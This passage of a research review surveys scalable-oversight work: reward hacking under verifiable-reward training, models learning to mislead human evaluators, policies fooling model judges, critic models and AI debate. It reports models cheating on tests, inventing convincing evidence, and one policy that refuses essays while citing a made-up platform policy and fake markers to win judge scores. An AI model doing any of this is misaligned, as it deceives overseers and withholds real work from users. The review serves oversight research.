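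METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because doing so removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It believed, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the highest figure is probably the most misleading.

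The model's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR warned that a later model with far fewer visible problems might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Carry-over to tasks without a checker

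RLVR would matter more for oversight if models trained on checkable tasks also became better at other work. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) offers some evidence that they do. Models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also did well outside mathematics, while models trained to imitate worked solutions did not. The study attributes the difference to the much larger changes that imitation made to the models' internal representations.

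The evidence is less encouraging for open-ended requests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward, then measured the quality of open-ended answers on two benchmarks. A model checked the answers to the web questions, which cover many subjects.

| Training prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checker | 29.9 | 64.2 |
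| Web questions | Checker | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics and chat, half each | Reward model | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 |

More checkable data did not help, as a model trained on 46 times as many web questions scored 30.3 and 65.0. Training carried over better in the opposite direction, with training on chat with a reward model nearly matching RLVR on mathematics and code. The size of the reward model's lead is uncertain because the benchmarks rely on AI judges, which may share the reward model's preferences. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, that a policy can learn to fool such judges.

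DeepSeek had the same difficulty with R1-Zero, which was weak at writing and open-ended questions. When DeepSeek trained R1, it therefore brought back reward models for general requests. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

These comparisons measured the models' skill but not their conduct. Some evidence suggests that bad conduct carries over, at least between coding tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment built for studying reward hacking and then tested them on problems from the programming site LeetCode. The models had cheated on up to 14% of the answers that passed the visible tests. The LeetCode problems also had tests to exploit, so this result doesn't show how the models would behave on a task without any. It would take separate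 experiments to find out whether learning to cheat on tests also causes broader misalignment.

### Part of the problem solved, or postponed

There is a good case that RLVR solved part of the oversight problem. A model can now learn from correct grades on math problems that its trainers could not solve, as long as the answers are known. For formal proofs, a program checks the reasoning too. On this view, faulty tests are an engineering problem, and developers can use better models to find the faults, as OpenAI did in its audits. The effect of simple instructions on GPT-5 also suggests that some cheating comes from unclear directions and is easy to prevent.

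The less favourable reading is that RLVR let developers build more capable models before they had learned to grade those models' work. Training on imperfect tests also rewards models for exploiting the tests' flaws, which supervisors now have to watch for. Cheating on SWE-bench tasks remained common even under strict instructions, and METR found more cheating in a model released the following year.

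The first reading seems right for formal proofs, where passing the check is almost the whole task. It is only partly right for software, because tests only approximate what the user wants. The second reading fits the 2023 plan better, because that plan relied on an automated alignment researcher. A program can check whether that researcher's code runs, but not whether the experiment was worth running or whether the conclusion follows from the results.

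## Grading work that no program can check

A task is fuzzy when no program can check the result and competent people may disagree about it. Research involves many such tasks, including deciding whether a conclusion follows from an experiment, choosing which of ten experiments to run first, and working out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Giving advice is often fuzzy too, since two good career advisers may disagree about whether a client should leave a secure job for a start-up, and the client may never learn who was right. With long documents, the problem is often an omission. A two-page summary of a 400-page inquiry can be entirely true and still leave out the most important finding.

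Tasks that look checkable, such as coding, also involve fuzzy decisions that unit tests don't cover. One commenter on Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) points out that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of these decisions, such as how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention.

Developers who train models on tasks that no program can check often use another model to grade the work. To test these grading methods, researchers again mostly use questions with known answers and withhold the answers from the judge. This imitates a judge who can't look anything up, but it leaves out disagreement between experts.

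### Judges, rubrics and critics

The simplest method is to show a model the request and the response and ask for a score. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the judge gives a whole number from 0 to 9. The reward is the expected score, Σ x·p(x), where p(x) is the probability the judge assigns to score x. If the judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the reward is 7.4. The decimals matter because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses, and many responses would otherwise tie at 7.

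A judge can also reason before it scores, which usually makes it more accurate but takes much more compute. Liu and colleagues' most thorough judges wrote almost 1,000 tokens of reasoning per response, and running them took as many machines as training the policy.

A rubric gives the judge written criteria for the particular request. For the blood-pressure analysis, the criteria might include reporting how many patients left each trial early and explaining why they left. An expert can write the criteria once, and a model can apply them to thousands of responses. But a policy can satisfy the wording without doing the work, for instance by mentioning the missing patients in one sentence and then ignoring them.

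A critic, like the one that helped the statistician, comments on the particular response before a human or model judge grades it. But critics sometimes report errors that aren't there, and a judge that can't check the comments may accept them.

### Human evaluators after feedback training

Human judges can become less accurate at evaluating a model's work as the model trains on their preferences. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, one that answered questions about stories from QuALITY and one that wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and its supporting argument, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

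For the stories, the rewards came from models trained on human preferences, either general preferences from Chatbot Arena or judgments of this task. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved of their work more often.

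| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, the story model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators resorted to running tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one.

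A team without ground truth would have seen approval rise by 6 to 14 points while its evaluators worked at least as hard as before, and would probably have concluded that training had worked. Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks by the developers might not help, since developers are also human and could be misled in the same way.

However, the story experiments had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward model never received the story, and the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of stories that averaged around 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The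 policy could not learn to answer correctly, so training could only improve its arguments.

They then gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The original effect therefore seems fragile. Chandna and colleagues reran only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the programming prompts were cut short, but they did not rerun that experiment, so the programming result remains the stronger half of the evidence.

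In Wen and colleagues' story experiments, the policy and the reward model both lacked the full story, and in the corrected version both had it. Neither set-up covers the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which a superhuman policy has the answer but its judge does not. A useful follow-up would give the full story to the policy alone.

### Policies that fool model judges

Liu and colleagues studied model judges by treating the grades of a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller judges to imitate those grades, trained policies against the smaller judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the results. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

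Judges that didn't reason eventually gave policies close to the maximum score of 9, while the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. A team could have caught the problem by having a stronger model regrade a sample of the outputs.

With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. The researchers read the outputs of one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples, and the model did the same in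 all of them. Rules against such tricks in the judge's prompt did not stop it, even after the researchers rewrote the rules to target this particular trick.

The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which put this small model just behind OpenAI's o3. Policies trained from two other base models did not do as well. A team that relied on automated scores would have seen gains on its training reward, a stronger judge's scores and an outside benchmark, while a person reading a few responses would have noticed the problem at once.

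Reading is less effective against the errors in Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics using only the model's own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the solution, and training made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. One round of training raised the judge's pass rate from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

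The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Here a is the policy's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m is the share of right answers it rejects. The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, so a policy that is usually right has little room for this kind of hacking. At the starting accuracy of 0.209, the limit was 0.791, and the measured gap reached 0.735. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy started at 0.836 and the gap was 0.086. This is a problem for scalable oversight because the gap can be largest on tasks the policy usually gets wrong, where developers most need a reliable judge.

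Asking other judges did not help much. The answers that fooled the policy's own judge also fooled models from other developers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

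Using the three-judge panel as the reward made the problem worse, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges. The panel then accepted 73.3% of the policy's wrong answers. Choosing between finished answers can also cause the problem, even without training. When a judge picked the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap between its approval and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.588.

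To a team without ground truth, Zhou's model would appear to have become much better at mathematics, and judges from other developers would seem to confirm it. The wrong answers were short and well laid out. To discover the errors, the team would have had to solve some of the problems itself. With accuracy at 20%, about 16 of the first 20 answers it checked would have been wrong.

Zhou found that the judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, but seeing a proposed answer biased it towards that answer. When told to recompute the result, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. A similar check was used as the training reward, with the judge solving the problem without seeing the proposed answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

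This fix requires a judge that can solve the task and a final answer that either matches or doesn't. On code, committing to a solution first made the smallest judge's results worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Fuzzy tasks usually meet neither condition. Zhou suggests a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

### Training a critic

If judges miss errors because they don't know where to look, a critic may help more than another judge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), from the scalable oversight group of OpenAI's Superalignment team, describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to comment on code.

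The difficulty in training a critic is that the people rating its comments may not know whether they are right. McAleese and colleagues' solution was to have contractors insert the errors themselves:

1. A contractor added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if reporting it in a code review. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
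2. The same contractor compared three model-written critiques with their own description. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or included invented bugs and trivial complaints. They also gave an overall rating.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score highly.

A contractor who knows about one real bug is much less likely to give a critique a good rating just because it sounds right, which was the concern Filan had raised with Leike. Knowing about that bug gives less protection against invented bugs, because the contractor still has to check every other claim. The training data also included some unmodified code. Contractors agreed less about critiques of that code, and critics trained on it did worse.

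Longer critiques catch more bugs but also invent more. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of highlighted passages

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and highlights three passages, while another scores 1.6 and highlights six. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the first critique wins, 2.3 to 2.2. With a bonus of 0.2, the second wins, 2.8 to 2.6. A developer might choose a large bonus if an expert will check every comment, and a small one if the comments go to a judge who tends to believe them.

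CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without AI help. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When critiques covered ChatGPT's own errors rather than inserted ones, raters preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier raters had marked as flawless, mostly on tasks other than code.

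In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit them. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. They also wrote more thorough reviews than contractors without help. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering out false claims. This filtering should keep working as long as people can tell real bugs from invented ones.

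These are among the best results for any method of assisting human graders, because the code came from real user requests and the contractors were the people who graded ChatGPT. But McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of the critiques, not whether better critiques lead to a better policy. Contractors inserted some of the bugs and the rest were ordinary model errors, whereas a policy trained against the critic might learn to make errors the critic misses. Wen and colleagues point out that most work on AI assistance for evaluators has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

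A critic model can also be trained on whether its comments lead to better work. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic for how well a fixed code-writing model corrected its programs after reading the comments. This required no human ratings, and repeated rounds of criticism and revision improved results on difficult coding benchmarks by up to 106.1%. The critic gets no reward for inventing bugs if the program doesn't improve. On tasks that no program can check, though, someone would still have to judge whether the revision was better.

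### Weak critics and stronger models

CriticGPT and ChatGPT came from the same model family, but overseers of superhuman systems would need a critic that also works when it is much weaker than the model it critiques. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by having a small model comment on a larger model's answer, which the larger model then revised. The critic could suggest, for instance, that the answer had overlooked a condition, without having to solve the problem or give a verdict.

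On 60 competition mathematics problems, the critic alone solved 40.0% and the stronger model alone solved 71.7%. With the critic's comments, the stronger model solved 75.0%, or two more problems. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. The largest gain was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

The experiment never had the strong model revise its answer without a critique, so some of these gains may come from getting a second try. A comparison with deliberately bad critiques suggests how much. The researchers allowed 16 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. For the bad critiques, they picked ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one where they could.

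| Benchmark | No revision | Revision with the critic's comments | Revision with a bad critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |

On IFEval, most of the gain remained even with bad critiques, so the quality of the critiques probably contributed little to it. On GPQA, the gain disappeared with bad critiques, which is better evidence that useful critiques from a weak model can help a stronger one.

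Jin and colleagues also trained the stronger model to produce the answers it would have given with a critique, without seeing one. Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed close to that level. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. They kept a critique for training only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Checking correctness requires ground truth, so the method would need a different filter for fuzzy tasks.

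Prover-verifier games train a model to write work that is easier to check. The model, called the prover, writes solutions, and a verifier learns to tell which are correct. The prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, which encourages it to explain its steps clearly. Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2024 that these games made model outputs more legible. However, training the verifier requires knowing which solutions are correct.

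### Little progress on hard fuzzy tasks

These dependencies on known answers may help explain why Anthropic had not made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for a good part of 2025. Leike reports this in *Alignment is not solved* but gives no experimental details, so outsiders can't judge which methods failed or by how much. The post is otherwise the most optimistic he has been about alignment, which makes the admission more credible.

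Leike says his team doesn't really know why. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge think harder make no difference. If people can judge a story about as well from a first impression as after an hour's analysis, a better-reasoned grade won't match their labels any more closely. If so, the methods might still work on harder tasks, but the available data can't show whether they do.

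Some of Liu and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, but they don't show that longer reasoning makes a judge more accurate. When they increased a judge's average reasoning from 43 to 982 tokens, its agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 79.9 to 89.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. gpt-oss-120b had reasoned at length to reach its verdicts, and the small judges had learned from that reasoning, so reasoning longer would make them agree with it more often whether or not it was right. Testing Leike's guess would require human labels on tasks where careful thought is known to beat a quick impression.

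Rubrics have produced more encouraging results, at least for judging fixed sets of responses. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each request, following an approach Gunjal and colleagues proposed in 2025. The rubrics raised the agreement score of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9. After training, its agreement score was 87.8 without rubrics and 89.7 with them, slightly higher than the best reasoning judge's. This judge did not reason before scoring responses, however, and policies trained against it still learned to exploit it. High agreement on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence that a judge will accurately assess responses that a policy has optimized to score well.

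This early result is also discouraging for Zhou's suggestion that judges commit to a rubric in advance, since the model that wrote the rubrics was given only the request. A judge that both reasons and uses a rubric might do better.

Leike still thinks rubrics could work for parts of alignment research. Researchers would write a rubric, train a model against it, and refine it until it was so hard to exploit that the model produced something interesting. This seems worth trying where a person can recognize an exploit by reading the output, as with the invented platform policies. It is much less promising for errors like those in Wen and colleagues' study, where evaluators often approved incorrect programs even after running their own tests.

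## Using debate to help a weaker judge decide

A critic can mislead a judge who has no way of checking its comments. Debate tries to fix this by letting another model answer back. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to align AI systems stronger than humans:

1. Two equally capable models give different answers to a question.
2. They take turns making short statements, each defending its own answer and attacking the other's.
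3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which debater is right.
4. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

Most experiments so far leave out the last step. They set up debates between people or between already trained models, and measure how often the judge picks the right answer.

### The central claim

Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it. If this is true, honesty is the best strategy, and the judge only has to decide the final point of the debate.

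In the blood-pressure example, one debater might argue that the drug is safe, and the other might reply that the code drops patients who left early. The first says they left for unrelated reasons, and the second names a trial in which most of them left because of kidney trouble. The statistician reads the records of that trial and decides without reading the other 39.

Debate spares the judge more checking as the argument gets longer. Suppose an argument has a million steps. If each round one debater splits what remains into ten equal parts and the other picks the part that contains the error, six rounds narrow the argument to a single step.

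Irving and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that, with ideal debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps. For a problem of size 100, that could mean 2^100 steps, too many for any computer to finish in practice. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps (100², for instance), even if its opponent can use exponentially many.

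Most experiments test only indirectly whether lying is harder in practice, because a debater told to defend a wrong answer may believe that answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore recorded four models' own views on 145 moral and other contested questions before any debate. The models were more persuasive when they defended those views, which supports the claim that lying is harder. However, another model rated their arguments against their own views as higher in quality. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the description of the judge.

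### Arguments too large to refute

Splitting up an argument helps only if the honest debater can find the part that is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, uses an example Barnes gave in 2020 to illustrate how the debater can fail to find it.

Suppose the question is whether a number x with hundreds of digits is prime, and x is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater argues that x is prime by dividing the possible factors, from 2 up to √x, into 1,000 ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater can quickly test whether x is prime and learn that it isn't, but no known method for ordinary computers can find the factors of such a number in a reasonable time. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument is wrong but can't say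 where. If it picks a range at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error.

A judge could run the same fast test and catch this lie. Debate is more worrying when no such test exists, as in much of research. A judge who accepts every argument that nobody can fault will accept large false ones, but if she instead rejects every argument whose opponent complains without naming an error, she will reject large true ones.

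In prover-estimator debate, the prover still splits its claim into parts, but its opponent, the estimator, now gives each part a probability of being true. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%, which means it expects one of them to be false. The prover can challenge any probability it thinks is wrong, but it doesn't know which claim is false either, so it has no challenge it can expect to win.

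This protection depends on stability assumptions. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), honest debaters can win with computing resources comparable to those of dishonest opponents only if, roughly, small errors in the probabilities of the parts do not change the answer to the whole question. The argument about ranges violates this condition, since one false claim in 1,000 reverses the conclusion, so an honest debater with a number that really is prime would need a different argument. A conclusion that rests on forty trials, each contributing a little, comes closer to meeting the condition. It is unclear how many arguments in AI research would meet it.

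*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists several requirements besides a solution to obfuscated arguments, including good human input and guarantees that the models explore enough strategies in training. Even if all of these are met, the sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster.

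### Debates about material the judge can't see

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison, using questions about stories that the judge could not read. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

When people were the experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted that evidence. When AI models were the experts, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies.

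Khan and others reported better results with AI debaters in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate*, their human judges were 88% accurate, compared with a baseline of 60%. The baseline judges heard no debate, so the 28-point difference includes the benefit of hearing from someone who had read the story. It is therefore not comparable with the 10-point gain over consultancy in the earlier study.

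A fairer comparison is double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants who defend different answers but never respond to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used it with models they had trained for each role:

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
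| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage on the easy questions and a little over half of it on the hard ones.

Hiding an image from the judge gives similar results to hiding a text. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), judges who could not see the image did better with debate than with consultancy. The paper warns that an eloquent debater can still mislead such a judge by describing things that aren't in the image.

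Letting the judge check a few facts can backfire. In a small experiment in 2026, copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented worlds. The judge could use another model to check whether a reference text supported particular statements.

| Judge | Dishonest debater's win rate, no checks | Two checks | Five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

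The small judge's typical mistake was to confirm a true but irrelevant statement and then side with the debater who made it. The large judge more often lost confidence in the honest debater because the checking model had rejected a roughly true statement. A better checking model might prevent the second problem, but people could easily make the first mistake too.

### Debates with everything visible

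A 2024 Google DeepMind study by Kenton and others extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. But when judges could see all the material, they did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question alone.

Consultancy in this form is also a weak baseline for debate, because developers would not normally tell a model to defend an answer it considers wrong. Elasky and colleagues used a more realistic version, in which the consultant defends its own answer. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution, and a critic running on the same model decides whether to agree or disagree with it. Both then argue for two rounds. The judge sees the problem and the solution, and decides whether the solution is correct.

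They scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge who approves of everything can have a decent accuracy. For the correct solutions, F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones accepted and FN the number of correct ones rejected. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for wrong solutions. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8%. The two F1 scores are 0.756 and 0, so the macro-F1 is only 0.378.

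Debate improved macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. The larger Qwen pair's gain on code shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the policy for producing it.

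Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the others:

- The critic was better at classifying solutions than a judge who saw only the solution. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better at judging solutions than at writing them, which was true in every pair.
- The judge worked through the problem itself and didn't just summarize what the critic had written. In the successful pairs, reviewers found this in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts after debates. It was 53% for the smaller Qwen pair and 31% for gpt-oss, whose judge had done it in 82% of cases after consultancy.

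Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A developer grading finished answers could therefore stop after one critique, which takes much less compute. Rebuttals might matter more in training or for arguments too long to assess at once, but the study tested neither.

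### The mathematics results

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post rewritten in June 2026, adds three pairs on mathematics problems. It counts debate as successful in five of the eight cases, but its scores also allow a stricter comparison. The table lists debate's gain over full consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution, and the gain from adding one critique to a solution that nobody argues for. Both gains are in macro-F1 points, calculated from rounded scores.

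| Task | Stronger model | Full debate over full consultancy | One critique over the solution alone | Accuracy gain of debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +14.0 | +17.7 | +10.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +15.8 | +14.0 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | +14.1 | +18.5 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | +1.4 | −1.6 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | −0.2 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
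| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | +15.5 | +6.8 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | +6.4 | −2.3 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | +3.4 | 0.0 | +1.5 |

For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beat consultancy, but the judge did at least as well when it saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues found that full consultancy made judges agree with wrong solutions much more often. In this case, debate seems only to have reversed this effect, which a developer could avoid by not asking the proposer to argue. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate clearly helped in four of the eight cases, and it helped less on mathematics than elsewhere.

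The accuracy gains are included because a commenter on the post pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges with more balanced verdicts, even if they are guessing. The authors replied that this effect was far too small to explain the results. They also found significant gains in all five successful cases on a measure that scores random guessing at zero.

More seriously, the judges may have been copying the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because the critic makes more mistakes on harder problems, but the authors think the judges were probably accepting the critic's verdicts without checking them. This seems to conflict with the high rates of independent checking in the original paper, but the reviewers had calculated those rates only from correct verdicts, which exclude every case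 in which a judge copied the critic's mistake.

If the judge mostly adopts the critic's verdict, debate works only if the critic is honest. The same commenter called the method a "scaffolded grader" and thought researchers should test debaters who oppose each other. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debates under training.

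### People and models as judges

Debates with real opposition gave mixed results in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, in which half of the judges started with a false belief. Among people who judged debates, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among people who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, but it also finished almost 9 points above the consultant group.

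Combining several people's verdicts worked better still. When the researchers weighted the votes in small groups by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

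The model judges had no such consistent benefit. Without any implanted belief, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma ended up no better than chance, so a debate can lead a very weak judge away from correct answers.

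An earlier study by Rahman and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), was more favourable to model judges. It used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have strong views. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10% over consultancy. Model judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for model judges without personas.

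### Letting the experts settle it

Debaters who must stick to their positions can't concede a point even when the other side convinces them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step behind their disagreement. After each exchange, either model can adopt the other's answer. The judge reads the transcript once the models agree, or after five turns.

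Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two models had the right answer. The judges were much weaker models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better of the two expert models, alone | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge picking at random would have scored 50%. Debate therefore didn't help these judges decide which expert to believe. Disagreement resolution did much better, but no better on average than always trusting the stronger expert. It beat that rule for one pair of models (67.6% against 64.9%) and scored well below it for the other (56.5% against 64.4%).

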